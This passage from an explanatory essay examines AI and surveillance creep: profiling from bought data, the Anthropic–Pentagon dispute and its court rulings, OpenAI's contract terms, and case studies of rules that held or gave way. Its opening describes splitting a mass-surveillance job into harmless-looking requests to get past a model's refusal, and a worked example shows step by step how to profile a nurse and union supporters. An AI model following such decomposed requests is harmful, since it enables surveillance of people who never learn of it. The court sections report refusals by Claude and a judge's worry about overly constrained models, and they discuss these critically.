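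A developer can train a model to refuse to spy on a whole population, but an agency could split the job into harmless-looking requests, as the hackers who used Claude did. The agency's program could send the model one person's records at a time and ask for a summary, as if for a routine background check.

### Joining bought data into one profile

Data brokers sell much of the necessary data, which phone apps and websites collect. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, describe what the US military has bought in a court brief accompanying their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from US phones for two and a half years. Special Operations Command bought a product called Locate X, whose users can draw a shape on a map, see which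 phones were inside it, and follow one of them elsewhere. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other parts of the military bought "netflow" records, which log connections between computers and can reveal what someone does online.

Location records often come without names. In a hypothetical example, an agency starts with the records of one phone whose owner is not named and asks a model to do four office tasks.

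| Task | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Bought location data for the phone | It spends nights at one house and weekdays at a hospital |
| Link names | Property records and the hospital's staff page | One of the two adults at the house is a nurse there, so the phone is probably hers |
| Summarize | Bought browsing records for the house | Someone there often visits a debt advice site |
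| Translate | Public posts in Spanish, read alongside location data for other phones | On three Tuesdays her phone was in a hall with the same 30 phones, and the posts invite hospital staff there to discuss forming a union |

The agency now has the nurse's name, address and employer, and evidence of a possible money problem. It has also identified the phones of 30 probable union supporters, whom it can name in the same way. Someone could use this information to put pressure on her. Parts of the profile may be wrong, since the debts could be her husband's and she might go to the hall for choir practice in the next room. A summary that leaves out the word "probably" would hide this uncertainty.

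The ACLU and CDT write that AI can now digest "in moments" data that would once have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. Nobody has published the cost of profiling a person this way, so the figures below are based on assumptions. They assume an analyst takes four hours per person and costs $75 an hour, including overheads, while a model processes 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per person at an average of $5 per million tokens, or $1 in total. In the last row, an analyst also spends 15 minutes checking the model's work. The figures exclude the cost of buying the data and setting up the system.

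| | One person | One million people | 260 million people, or nearly every US adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | $300 | $300 million | $78 billion |
| Model alone | $1 | $1 million | $260 million |
| Model and a human check | $19.75 | about $20 million | about $5.1 billion |

Even if the model cost ten times as much, profiling nearly every adult would cost $2.6 billion, which a military that spends more than $800 billion a year could afford. The human check makes up about 95 percent of the cost in the last row, so a manager who needed to save money would be tempted to drop it. If one profile in 20 described the wrong person without the check, 13 million adults would have a false profile.

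The number of staff matters as much as the money. Without AI models, analysts would need 1.04 billion hours, or a year's work from 520,000 people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16 million. A government would have to recruit all these analysts and keep them quiet, and some might object. The need for so many people made it hard to profile a whole population even where no law forbade it, and cheap models remove much of that difficulty.

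### Why the government can buy the data

The main federal law on stored communications, passed in 1986, requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain data from phone and internet companies, but it doesn't cover purchases from data brokers. Under a 2016 Pentagon manual, anything the public can buy counts as "publicly available". The Defense Intelligence Agency reads *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's decision on phone location records, as too narrow to affect what it buys.

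One argument for letting American agencies buy this data is that advertisers and foreign governments can buy it too, so it would be odd to exclude only the agencies. But agencies, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence wrote in 2022 that smartphones had led billions of people to carry tracking devices, which the government would never have been allowed to require.

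### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a version made for national security work. The usage policy for that version allowed more than the public one, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The fullest account of what followed is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

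In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

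Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different laws, but negotiations continued. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

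### The case for each side

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the military fights, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. On this view, since the law already barred such surveillance, the prohibition's only effect was to give a private company the right to argue about what it meant.

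A supplier's opinions can also cause practical trouble. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure what it can rely on. Another supplier might use the same control for worse reasons, such as to help a political party or a foreign customer, and voters couldn't remove its managers.

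Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued separately for the two prohibitions. He wrote that current models are too unreliable to run weapons with no human involved, although such weapons may one day prove vital to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that "the law has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

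The two sides were partly using "surveillance" differently. Wiretapping without a warrant is already illegal, so if that is what mass surveillance means, the Pentagon would give up nothing by promising not to do it. But if the term includes buying and combining data, as in the nurse's case, much of it may be lawful, and Anthropic's terms are much more restrictive than "any lawful use".

The ACLU and CDT support Anthropic on this point and add that the executive branch often decides in secret what "lawful" means. For nearly a decade, for example, the NSA collected records of almost every American phone call under a law that allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. But their brief also raises a problem for Anthropic, which, according to press reports, had not objected to the use of Claude on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That data can include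 Americans' messages to foreigners. A private company had therefore decided for itself what counted as "mass surveillance", and the public had no say in that decision either.

### Two rulings on two designations

Anthropic sued over one designation in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. It sued over the other in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same on 8 April. The appeals court weighed the risk to military AI during an armed conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

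Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a supply chain risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Limit on Claude that the court stressed | A contract term that Anthropic can't enforce by technical means | Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model |
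| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One soon afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains some of the disagreement, but the judges also read the facts differently. Lin pointed out that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government had dropped its early claim that the company might have a back door, and conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. She thought the government's remaining complaint was about Anthropic's attitude. She also noted that agencies had kept discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos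 model, which would be strange if they thought the company was a saboteur.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, was more concerned with Claude's training. Anthropic trains its models to follow general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would do what it needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

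This is a reasonable worry, because a model trained to value privacy might refuse a surveillance task even after its maker had signed a contract allowing it. The evidence that this had happened to the military is thin, though. Lin found that the refusals the government cited were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial model. She also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before using it, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss unwanted refusals. Testing can miss rare cases, however, and a military has more reason than most customers to care about those.

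Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026) in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The technology trade association CCIA also objects, arguing in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves government contractors uncertain.

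Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin blocked the wider measures, so other agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for their other work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

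### OpenAI's terms and their amendment

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement and published parts of it the next day. The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It listed existing laws and Pentagon rules on surveillance, and barred the models from independently directing weapons where law or policy already required human control. OpenAI said these terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance. But the Pentagon considers it legal to buy Americans' location data, so a promise to obey existing law might not have protected the nurse.

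Critics, including some of OpenAI's own users, made this point immediately. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The amendment specifically covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its models without a further change to the contract.

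The amended terms address purchased data more explicitly than the phrase "mass surveillance of Americans" does. They also make it harder to understand why the Pentagon found Anthropic's prohibition intolerable. One explanation is that OpenAI presented its limit as consistent with existing law, which let the Pentagon say it had given up no lawful use. Lin's explanation is that officials mainly wanted to make an example of a company that had criticized them in public.

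The amendment depends heavily on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The ACLU and CDT describe how agencies buy huge datasets in search of foreigners, keep the Americans' records that come with them, and call that part of the collection unintentional. An agency could try the same argument about using a model to read those records. The exclusion of the NSA is a stronger limit, since the NSA buys browsing data, but OpenAI and the Pentagon can agree to lift the exclusion.

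### What a contract term can do

A contract term of this kind is a use-based rule, and it is hard to enforce because the customer holds the evidence. The Pentagon's version of Claude records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to profile the nurse, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from the Pentagon itself. The nurse would also have struggled to enforce the term, because she isn't a party to the contract and probably wouldn't have known the profile existed.

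OpenAI tried to deal with this by running its models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff. This arrangement could reveal some misuse that Anthropic could not see. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor and later apologized for the memo's tone. Whether the safeguards work depends on how much of the Pentagon's activity OpenAI's staff can see, and on whether the company would risk a large contract by complaining.

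Even a term the supplier could enforce would protect people only while the customer needed that supplier. Suppose four companies have equally good models, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing a harmful use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the customer has about a 59 percent chance of finding one that agrees. In practice the companies watch each other. A public refusal may encourage others to refuse, as the OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief supporting Anthropic presumably hoped. It may also show them how much business they could win by accepting. An agency can also avoid asking any company by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

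A supplier's refusal has some force because replacing the supplier takes time. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and until then it still depended on the company it had called a threat. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that officials didn't think Claude was easy to replace. But a supplier can use this leverage only once or twice, because a customer that has had to replace one model in a hurry will probably keep a second one ready.

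Anthropic's terms had more effect on public debate than on what the Pentagon could do. The dispute made the purchase of Americans' data a national news story, and OpenAI's amendment probably wouldn't exist without the dispute. The terms could also have restrained officials from within the government, since government lawyers read contracts and an analyst told to break one can cite it when objecting.

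A law against buying the data would apply to every agency it named, whichever model the agency used. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

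## Which kinds of rule held and which gave way

The table lists one example from each of the nine cases, with the rule that was supposed to limit the system to its approved use.

| Case | Approved use | What it left behind | Later use | Rule in force | Who could change the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population registers: 1940 US census | Statistics | Answers and local counts | Removing Japanese Americans; a list of names | 1929 confidentiality law | Congress | Repealed in 1942, back in force in 1947 |
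| Airport face matching | Confirming departures | Photos and search software | Identifying people on the street | DHS directive | DHS | Apparently withdrawn after 17 months |
| Joined records: US tax files | Collecting tax | Home addresses | Finding people to deport | Tax confidentiality law | Congress | Broken in 2025, then enforced by a court |
| Image matching: GIFCT | Finding propaganda from UN-listed groups | Shared database of hashes | Finding attackers' videos and manifestos | GIFCT's own categories | GIFCT | Widened several times |
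| License plate cameras | Finding stolen cars and missing people | Stored readings and a national network | Immigration searches | State limits on sharing | State legislatures | Often evaded |
| Contact tracing: TraceTogether | Warning contacts | Contact records | Police evidence | A minister's promise, then a statute | Parliament, for the statute | Promise failed, statute held |
| Live face recognition: UK immigration | Catching returning deportees | Equipment and procedures | Finding people for administrative enforcement | The agency's policy | The agency | Widened twice in a year |
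| Dual-use AI: drug design | Designing medicines | Predictions of toxicity | Proposing poisons, as a test | The company kept the model private | The company | Held |
| General-purpose AI: Claude at the Pentagon | Military and intelligence work | A model that can do many tasks | "Any lawful use", as demanded | Two contract prohibitions | Both parties | Anthropic refused and lost the customer |

Rules seldom lasted long when the organisation they bound wanted a new use and had the power to change them. Rules that only a legislature could change held better, although the tax service broke one of them. The drug company could have changed its own rule at any time, but it had no reason to want the poisons.

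### Why one step makes the next more likely

A warning that one approval will lead to a worse one is a slippery slope argument, and many such arguments are bad. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer proposed a test for them in 1985. According to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, the test is that the decision that seems right today has to make a wrong decision more likely later. The blog's example is income tax. The US government has the power to tax incomes at 100 percent but no incentive to, and a moderate tax doesn't create one. Schauer thought people often exaggerated the danger of slippery slopes.

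Anyone who objects to airport cameras because they could lead to street searches therefore has to explain how the cameras make the searches more likely. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh offers several explanations in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), and the most useful one here is that the first step makes the second cheaper.

His example is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20 percent of voters oppose the cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. Thirty percent of the people who like cameras think installing them costs too much.

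| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Install cameras without face recognition | 14% + 42% = 56% |
| Install cameras with face recognition | 42% |
| Add face recognition to existing cameras at no extra cost | 60% |

Voters would reject cameras with face recognition if they had to pay for everything at once, but they would approve the same system in two steps. The people who wanted only cameras provide the deciding votes for the first step and end up with a system they oppose. This isn't obviously undemocratic, since 60 percent of voters liked face recognition all along, but it gives those who wanted only cameras a reason to vote against them.

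Volokh's second explanation is that a law can change attitudes. People often assume that an existing law has good reasons behind it, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. His third is that some steps are too small to draw much opposition. Voters have limited time and sensibly use it on larger questions, while anyone who fights a minor change risks looking like an extremist.

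The philosopher Wibren van der Burg, whom Volokh quotes, objects that a society able to stop now will also be able to stop later. Volokh replies that different people will make the later decision. Someone who sees a clear line between cameras and face recognition still has to ask whether other voters will draw it in the same place. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman require only that a slippery slope make the later step more likely, not certain.

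The economist Alfred Kahn described a different process in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the loss of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers preferred to drive or fly in good weather, so the railway lost too much money to continue, which left them without a train when snow closed the roads and the airport. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn writes that a hundred consumers may each choose something without wanting the combined result, and might have voted against that result if asked.

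Kahn's process only requires small choices to add up, even if none makes the next more likely. This happened in the five-system town, where each reviewer would have approved a system whatever the others did.

### Which cases fit

The strongest explanation is that reusing an existing system was cheaper and easier than building a new one. Immigration agents could search for faces on the street because the government already had the photos and the software. Building a national photo collection just for that purpose would have been slow and controversial. President Roosevelt openly gave the same reason when he told agencies to adopt the Social Security number. British immigration officers could borrow methods and equipment that the police had already tried.

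The effect of attitudes is harder to test. Volokh writes mainly about voters, legislators and judges, and says only that his analysis may also apply to officials. The cost mechanism easily applies to officials, who compare costs much as voters do. But the public learned of street face scans from leaked documents, so it can't have become used to them before they began. At most, years of airport cameras may have made the scans seem less strange to the officials who approved them.

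License plate cameras spread through small steps and small sums. Pflugerville's contract was too minor to interest anyone outside the town, and nobody asked the country whether it wanted a searchable record of most car journeys. Earlier adoptions also encouraged later ones to some extent. Police had to share their own readings to search other towns' cameras, so each town that joined made the network more useful to the next.

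Some cases fit none of these accounts. The Dutch population register made the German occupation more dangerous for Jews without making the invasion more likely, so a test that measures only likelihood would miss the danger. In Singapore, the police power to demand contact-tracing data was older than the app, so no later decision was needed to give police access. The drug-design model could propose poisons as soon as it could predict toxicity. Someone worried about such systems should ask what the worst plausible owner could do with them, and doesn't need to predict a series of steps.

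The philosopher Hugh LaFollette goes further in *Living on a Slippery Slope*. He thinks causal slippery slope arguments sway people too easily, and that even the sound ones can usually be replaced by a better argument. For a register that records religion, the better argument is easy to make, since the list would be deadly in the wrong hands. A better argument against a single town's license-plate cameras is harder to find, because most of the danger comes from the cameras in other towns.

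### How Sweden withdrew its safeguards

A system can also become more dangerous while its purpose stays the same. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi calls this a "safeguard rollback" in a chapter on Swedish surveillance law in *Privatsphäre* (Straub, 2023).

In the early 1970s, Sweden allowed courts to authorize preventive phone tapping of foreigners whom it considered members of terrorist organisations but could not safely send home. The taps usually affected no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a committee considered extending the power to other people but called further exceptions "out of the question". A second inquiry also rejected wider powers.

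The limit lasted until 2007, when Sweden gave its security service a wider power of preventive surveillance after the attacks in New York, Madrid and London. The government cited the old law for foreigners to show that the new one was not unprecedented. This is the clearest example here of Volokh's second mechanism, since officials used an exception as a precedent for a broader rule. But the attacks might have produced the new law anyway, and the limit did constrain surveillance for more than 30 years.

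The 2007 law originally required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit one of certain serious crimes. A review found that investigators could seldom meet this standard, and that when they could, they usually had enough evidence to justify an ordinary criminal investigation. From 2015 the law required only a "significant risk", with a lower standard for people linked to a dangerous organisation.

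Sweden similarly loosened its limits on police use of signals intelligence. When its signals intelligence agency gained access to internet cables in 2008, the police and the security service were not allowed to direct the agency's searches. They gained that power in 2013, on condition that they received nothing about matters already under criminal investigation. The government later found this condition impractical because intelligence about a planned attack would have to stop as soon as the police opened a case. It removed the condition in 2019 but kept a rule against using the intelligence in criminal investigations.

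The government had a reasonable practical argument each time. But safeguards nearly always make the work slower or harder, so the same argument could be made against almost any of them. Naarttijärvi points out that such changes attract little attention because they are technical. In the United States, a single CBP rule removed the age exemptions from departure checks and ended the limit on pilot sites. The checks still compared passengers' faces with their travel records, so someone looking only for a new purpose would have missed both changes.

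### Burglars in the Danish DNA database

Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) argue in *Reassembling surveillance creep* that technology spreads only when people take it up and change it. They support this with two stories about Denmark's police DNA database.

The database opened in 2000 for serious crimes such as murder and sexual assault, so police could not register people charged with burglary. But officers on the island of Bornholm, which had a burglary problem, noticed that the law let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. Burglars tended to leave cigarette ends and soft-drink bottles behind, and the officers stored DNA from the saliva on them, which a newer laboratory method could extract. When they charged someone with burglary, they took a blood sample and compared it with the database without adding it.

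Early in 2001 one suspect matched four stored traces, and police eventually charged him with 44 burglaries and thefts. Other districts copied the method. By 2004 more than half the profiles in the database were unidentified ones from burglaries. In 2005 parliament allowed police to register burglars and most other people charged with imprisonable offences.

Linking DNA databases across the EU went much more slowly. Countries agreed to do it by August 2011, so that police in one country could search another's database and learn within 15 minutes whether there was a match. But some countries had no database, and others recorded different parts of the DNA, which risked false matches, or used incompatible software. Five years after the deadline the network was only partly working, even though the governments wanted it.

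These cases are good evidence against the idea that creep is inevitable. They don't contradict Volokh, because people more often choose what takes little money and effort. On Bornholm, a few officers could begin with a loophole and a new laboratory method, whereas linking Europe's databases required new laws and software in many countries. The databases' incompatibility was an accidental safeguard, similar to Volokh's suggestion of buying street cameras that face recognition software can't use. But such a safeguard lasts only until someone makes the effort to remove it, as geneticists did when they eventually agreed on a common set of DNA markers.

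### Cases people remember because they drifted

All nine cases were worth describing because something changed or threatened to. Journalists don't report on a town that still uses its cameras only to find stolen cars, so a collection like this can show how drift happens but not how often.

The research has the same problem. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six AI systems, including Flock's plate readers, British face recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, including human checks that staff didn't carry out properly and the use of administrative records for policing. However, they chose surveillance, predictive policing and information control systems with enough public documentation to study, and controversial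 systems attract more documentation. A designer can therefore use the comparison to learn what to look for, but not to estimate what share of systems go wrong.

No proper count of which rules held and which gave way appears to exist. To make one, researchers would list systems when they were approved, before anyone knew how they would turn out, record each system's purpose and safeguards, and check them after five and ten years. Bøge and Lauritsen complained that there were few empirical studies of creep at all. Germany comes closest to measuring one part of the problem. In another chapter of Straub's collection, Ralf Poscher and Michael Kilchling report that official queries about bank accounts rose from an average of 290 a day in 2005 to 3,758 in 2018. This thirteenfold increase doesn't show how many of the new queries served a new purpose.

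Some systems have stayed within bounds. After more than a decade, an audit found almost nothing but abuse material on NCMEC's list. Apple and Google's exposure notification system never gave the police a list of contacts. Germany has charged trucks a motorway toll since 2005, using cameras and satellite positioning, under a law that forbids police to seize the data. In 2013 police used their own plate readers to catch a man who had been shooting at trucks on the motorways for years. The head of the federal police then asked for access to toll data in serious cases, but the law did not change.

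The toll law forbids even uses that most people would approve of, so the police had to spend more time and money. It has no list of serious crimes that a later government could extend. Still, a few successes picked from memory are no more representative than a few failures.

### Purpose limits and expiry dates

A purpose limit can fail because someone changes it or ignores it. How carefully it is worded seems to matter less than whether someone outside the agency can enforce it. The American tax rule was ignored, but it partly recovered because a judge could compare what the tax service had done with a statute. No court could enforce Singapore's original promise. The DHS directive was more detailed than either, but later officials could delete it.

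An expiry date, like the one on American record-matching agreements, forces someone to reconsider a permission that has become routine. But when the EU's temporary permission to scan messages lapsed, the companies kept scanning. Expiry works better if the equipment or data must also be removed, as when Singapore deleted its contact records and dismantled the servers.

An expiry date can also weaken a prohibition. In 2020, California began a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras. The legislature did not renew the ban, so police regained the option without anyone having to vote for it. Legislators who want caution should put the expiry date on the permission, so that the use ends unless they vote to renew it.

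### Designs that keep no data

Deleting data protects people even from officials who would ignore a rule. New Hampshire's police can't search last month's journeys if they have deleted the plate readings. But a design described as protecting privacy doesn't necessarily provide this protection.

*You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) examines methods that let organisations compute with data they can't read. Suppose one company knows who saw an advertisement and another knows who bought the product. Cryptography lets them combine these records without showing them to each other. Google and Mastercard used a technique of this kind. If the law covers only data that identify people, the companies may argue that it doesn't apply, even though they now know more about their customers' behaviour. Researchers in Boston put the same methods to good use, measuring pay gaps without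 seeing any employer's wage records.

The useful test is what the finished system lets someone find out. Exposure notification passes this test because its server couldn't produce a list of the people who had been near a murder victim. SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, fails it because the codes that replaced people's names mainly protected those the system didn't flag.

Another approach is to divide the data so that nobody can use them alone. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system for linking AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, to the people responsible for them. One government agency knows the person's identity and another knows which agent belongs to which coded reference, so neither can name the owner by itself. The system's builders concede that a state able to compel both agencies can identify the owner, but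 argue that this would at least leave a record in two places. Dividing data between two offices protects people only if one of them is willing to refuse. Germany's Luca app had a similar weakness, as the Mainz case showed.

### Local bans on face recognition

Law professor Woodrow Hartzog and philosopher Evan Selinger made the best-known case for a complete ban in their 2018 essay "Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression". People can't easily hide or change their faces, and cameras can capture them from a distance without their knowledge. Governments already hold named photos of most adults, and software can search images from cameras that are already in place. Hartzog and Selinger therefore expected rules on consent or proper use to fail, because such rules would let companies and police build the systems and get everyone used to them. They wanted a ban before that happened.

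"Privacy Nicks", a 2024 article co-written by Johanna Gunawan, argues that courts and regulators often judge privacy by what people expect and ignore intrusions that seem trivial. As people get used to these intrusions, they expect less privacy, so the law protects less. The GDPR's compatibility test has the same weakness.

The argument is weakest for harmless uses. A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner doesn't help anyone identify a stranger. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its departments from using face recognition. The ban turned out to cover city employees' iPhones, and the city had to amend it that December. A ban only on one-to-many searches, which compare one face with many others, would have avoided the problem.

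More than a dozen cities followed, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public. Several of these bans lasted, but others did not:

- New Orleans banned police use in December 2020. After a rise in violent crime, the council voted in July 2022 to let police search for suspects in such cases.
- Virginia barred local police from using the technology in 2021 unless the legislature approved it. The legislature did so the following year, with conditions.

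New Orleans then had trouble enforcing even the looser rule. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that for two years police had received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, although the council had allowed only searches for particular suspects.

The same newspaper found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which both had bans, had asked other police forces to run face recognition searches for them. San Francisco officers made at least five requests, which their department said produced no matches, while Austin officers received results at least 13 times. City bans also don't bind the federal government, so immigration agents could still scan faces in Minneapolis, which has banned its own police from using face recognition since 2021.

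These bans are use-based rules, since they leave the software on the market and the photos in state databases. They probably prevented a great deal of routine scanning, because a detective who has to ask another force for a favour will do it for a few cases and not for hundreds. They also left no local camera network for a later council to switch on. But the reversals came within about two years, when crime rose and councils faced pressure to use every available tool. Hartzog and Selinger would probably say this supports their case for a national ban. A national legislature can also reverse a ban, though it usually takes longer.

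### Reviewing the combined effect

None of these rules requires an assessment of what a new system will do when added to the others. Environmental law has required similar assessments for decades, because ten factories may ruin a river that one would barely harm. From 1978, US regulations required federal agencies to consider a project together with other past, present and reasonably foreseeable ones, whoever was responsible for them. The EU's stricter Habitats Directive requires authorities to assess a plan's effects on a protected site "in combination with other plans or projects", and normally forbids them to approve it unless they are sure it won't damage the site.

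The American version of the review requirement became weaker in 2025. The White House office that had written the regulations withdrew them, and the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a new railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining the railway might encourage, because those were separate projects.

Germany has begun to apply the idea to surveillance. In 2010 its Constitutional Court held that a legislature considering a new duty to store data must take into account all existing data collections, which together must not make it possible to reconstruct practically everything citizens do. Scholars call this assessment an *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, or overall surveillance account.

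Poscher and Kilchling, of a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg, describe an attempt to put numbers in this account. Their "surveillance barometer" scores how deeply each type of measure intrudes, based on factors such as its duration, the data involved and the rules on deletion, and combines that score with how often the authorities use the measure. On a provisional ten-point scale, scores for the same kind of request for phone records differed by up to a full point between German states because their laws had different safeguards. The hardest problem was comparing a very intrusive measure that police rarely use, such as secretly searching a computer, with a milder one that affects every air passenger.

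A barometer like this would detect many safeguard rollbacks, because a weaker safeguard raises the score even if the purpose stays the same. But adding up separate measures would not have protected the five-system town, where most of the harm came from the links between systems. A reviewer would have to list the systems that a new one could be linked to and work out what each pair would reveal. That is closer to the German court's test than to the barometer.

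That review would be hard to do when some systems are secret or belong to private companies. It would also need someone with the authority to refuse a third system after approving two identical ones. Still, a town council could start with a one-page list of every system it already has and who can search each one. With such a list, Pflugerville's council would have learned about the outside agencies before a resident told it.

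### When restricting a capability is worth the loss

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) offer a way to decide when to limit what an AI system can do or who can have it. They observe that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. Restrictions on capability are especially blunt because they apply long before anyone knows what a user will do, so society usually waits and punishes the crime or limits the damage.

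They would restrict a capability when later measures don't work well enough, the possible harm is large, and a reasonably precise restriction exists. Nuclear weapons easily meet the first two conditions, since defending a city against one is very hard. They weigh a restriction by multiplying two ratios. One compares the harm from misuse with the benefit from good use, and the other compares how much the restriction reduces each.

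Suppose a model does 100 units of good and 20 of harm a year. A filter that prevents half the harm and loses 5 percent of the good would prevent 10 units of harm and lose 5 of good. Removing the whole ability might prevent 90 percent of the harm but lose 40 percent of the good, which means giving up 40 units of good to avoid 18 of harm. The rule multiplies the ratio of harm to good, here 20/100 or 0.2, by the percentage of harm prevented divided by the percentage of good lost. A product above 1 means the restriction prevents more harm than the good it loses. The product is 0.2 × 10, or 2, for the filter and 0.2 × 2.25, or 0.45, for removing the ability.

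Weighing harms against benefits works well for poisons and hacking, where almost everyone agrees on what counts as harm. It works less well for function creep. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as using AI intentionally to achieve harmful outcomes, and they admit that people disagree about what is harmful. An immigration agency that searches travel photos would count each identification as a benefit. The balance also changes when someone connects the system to another one, so a calculation that was correct at the time of approval may no longer hold.

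The opposing view is that governments should regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has an obvious financial interest because it invests in AI companies, argued in 2025 that rules on development would burden small companies, while existing laws could punish harmful uses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a stronger version of the argument the same year in "AI as Normal Technology". A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters and secure accounts. They also warned that keeping powerful models in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

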